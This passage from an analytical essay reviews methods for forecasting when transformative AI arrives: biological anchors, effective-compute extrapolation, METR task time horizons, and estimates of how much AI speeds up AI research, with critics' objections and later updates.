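In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, conceded much of the criticism but still found the anchors useful. He wrote that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI by the brute trial and error that Cotra's calculation assumes. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on the temperature, Cotra's model leaves out factors that are sure to matter, such as how hard it is to collect training data, so it can't identify the most likely year.

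Instead he used it to judge which probabilities were reasonable. By 2060, according to the model, a developer could afford about the largest training run anyone might need, and by 2100 could afford to repeat the computation of all animal evolution. Given that much computing and decades of research, he would be surprised if nobody had succeeded.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
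|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% |

Yudkowsky also objected that even a loose upper limit on the computation assumes the imagined method would work at all, and he thought it probably wouldn't. Kosoy said the limit holds provided that engineers can find an algorithm at least as good as the brain's by the time they have the brain's computing power.

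The results since then support half of Karnofsky's argument. Nothing has happened to make 2060 or 2100 look too early, but his ceiling of 50% for 2036 has held up less well. He defended it partly by arguing that if long-horizon tasks were important, developers could hardly have enough computing by then. At the growth rate Cotra assumed, the long-horizon anchor is still 20 years away, but at the measured rate it is 8 years away, in about 2034. Karnofsky's limit on early dates depended more on the growth rate than his limit on late dates did.

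### Three different mistakes

Critics often treat all failed forecasts alike, though forecasters have made three separate mistakes.

Anyone can check a hardware forecast against prices and benchmark scores. Bostrom's and Moravec's forecasts were right. Kurzweil's was wrong, because $1,000 will not buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second until about 2031, roughly a decade after his date. Sandberg and Bostrom's joint forecast was also wrong. They expected $1 million to buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2019, but Frontier, which reached that speed in 2022, cost several hundred million dollars, though chips that work on low-precision numbers are far cheaper per operation.

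Showing that a forecast got the requirement wrong is much harder. If a machine does the work with less computation, the requirement was too high. But a faster machine that can't do the work proves very little, since it may only lack the right program. AI's failure to appear in 2005 therefore didn't refute the 10¹⁴ figure, and the modest amount of computation Kimi K3 needs is some evidence that the figure was about right for language.

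When forecasters published only a date for hardware to match the brain, readers often mistook it for the date when machines would become intelligent. Bostrom allowed separately for software and for access to the machines. Cotra addressed the problem by including the computation needed for training, but she still used the year when somebody could afford that training as a rough date for transformative AI.

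### Forecasts based on effective compute

Current forecasts use measures other than the brain, and each measure needs its own threshold. Forecasts based on effective compute are closest to the old method, because Davidson's model and the models based on it still extrapolate compute growth to the amount required for training.

The choice between the short and long horizons still moves the date by 7 to 17 years, depending on the growth rate. Cotra also caps the savings from algorithms, at a factor of 1,000 for the medium horizon, and by the estimate above developers have already used up a factor of 729. If the cap holds, physical computation has to close almost all of the remaining gap. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, the medium horizon would then be more than 6 years away instead of 4.5.

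Changes to several inputs can also offset each other. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander put his own assumptions into Cotra's spreadsheet in 2022. He changed the weights of the anchors, cut the maximum a developer would spend from 1% to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed that computing prices would fall more slowly and algorithms would improve faster. The median forecast moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

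Training compute has become less clear as a unit. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, the model before it, according to Epoch AI. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more, since OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who counts only final runs would therefore see a decline between the two models, even though the total compute used in development probably grew.

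Measures of the capacity to run AI models also give different growth rates. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI chips could do 4.6 times as much work for AI agents as a year earlier. Their arithmetic speed on 8-bit numbers grew only 2.6-fold. At those rates, a thousandfold increase would take 4.5 years by the first measure and 7.2 years by the second.

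### Forecasts based on the length of tasks

METR uses human time as its unit. Its testers record how long people take to finish a task, then see which tasks each AI model can complete. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. The forecaster only needs to know how fast the horizon grows, not how much computation a brain or a model performs.

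*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, the leading models had almost reached one working day in February 2026. This table starts from eight hours and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Years, doubling every 135 days | Years, doubling every 210 days |
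|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 4.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| One working year | 8.0 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Three working years | 9.6 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

No experiment has shown which row is correct. The AI Futures Project used time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give it up. In April 2026 the group cut its estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, and of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Simple extrapolation from an eight-hour horizon gives a shift of about 21 months, close to the actual change. The lower threshold accounts for 6 to 9 of those months, and the shorter doubling time for 12 to 14.

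The date also depends on the success rate required. In METR's original study, the horizon at 80% success was about a fifth as long as at 50%. Requiring 80% instead of 50% therefore delays reaching a given horizon by more than two doublings, or ten months at the 2025 rate.

Hours of human time are also an uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes the years when models were improving across the easier range will overstate the rate of progress.

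METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Forecasts based on the speed of research

The newest measure is how much AI already speeds up AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7, which matches 2^0.8.

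Their threshold is the Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They dated it in several ways:

| What they extrapolated | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
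| Research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Researchers' own reports of how much AI multiplies their work | mid-2028 |

Every row uses the same threshold, so the spread of more than a year comes from the measure and the method. The two dates for the capability index, which combines many test scores into one number, depend on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. The forecasts also depend on the threshold. The forecasters all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, but they give only a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

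Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase when staff become more productive.

The estimate behind the forecast is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its own contribution is between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. Lifland and colleagues assumed the low value for May 2026 in one version of their model, so at that end AI's contribution would not have grown since the spring. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues put the probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%.

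Kokotajlo and Lifland also compare events with the predictions in their own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would move its takeoff to superintelligence from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The figure depends on the averaging method. The median over individual predictions is 84%, which would end the takeoff about a year earlier. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their overall figure to about 75%.

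All the dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher depend on abilities that are hard to score, such as the judgment to choose a good research direction, which nobody can check automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If judgment improves more slowly than coding, a date based on a trend fitted mostly to coding will be too early, much as dates for hardware parity were when people read them as dates for intelligence.
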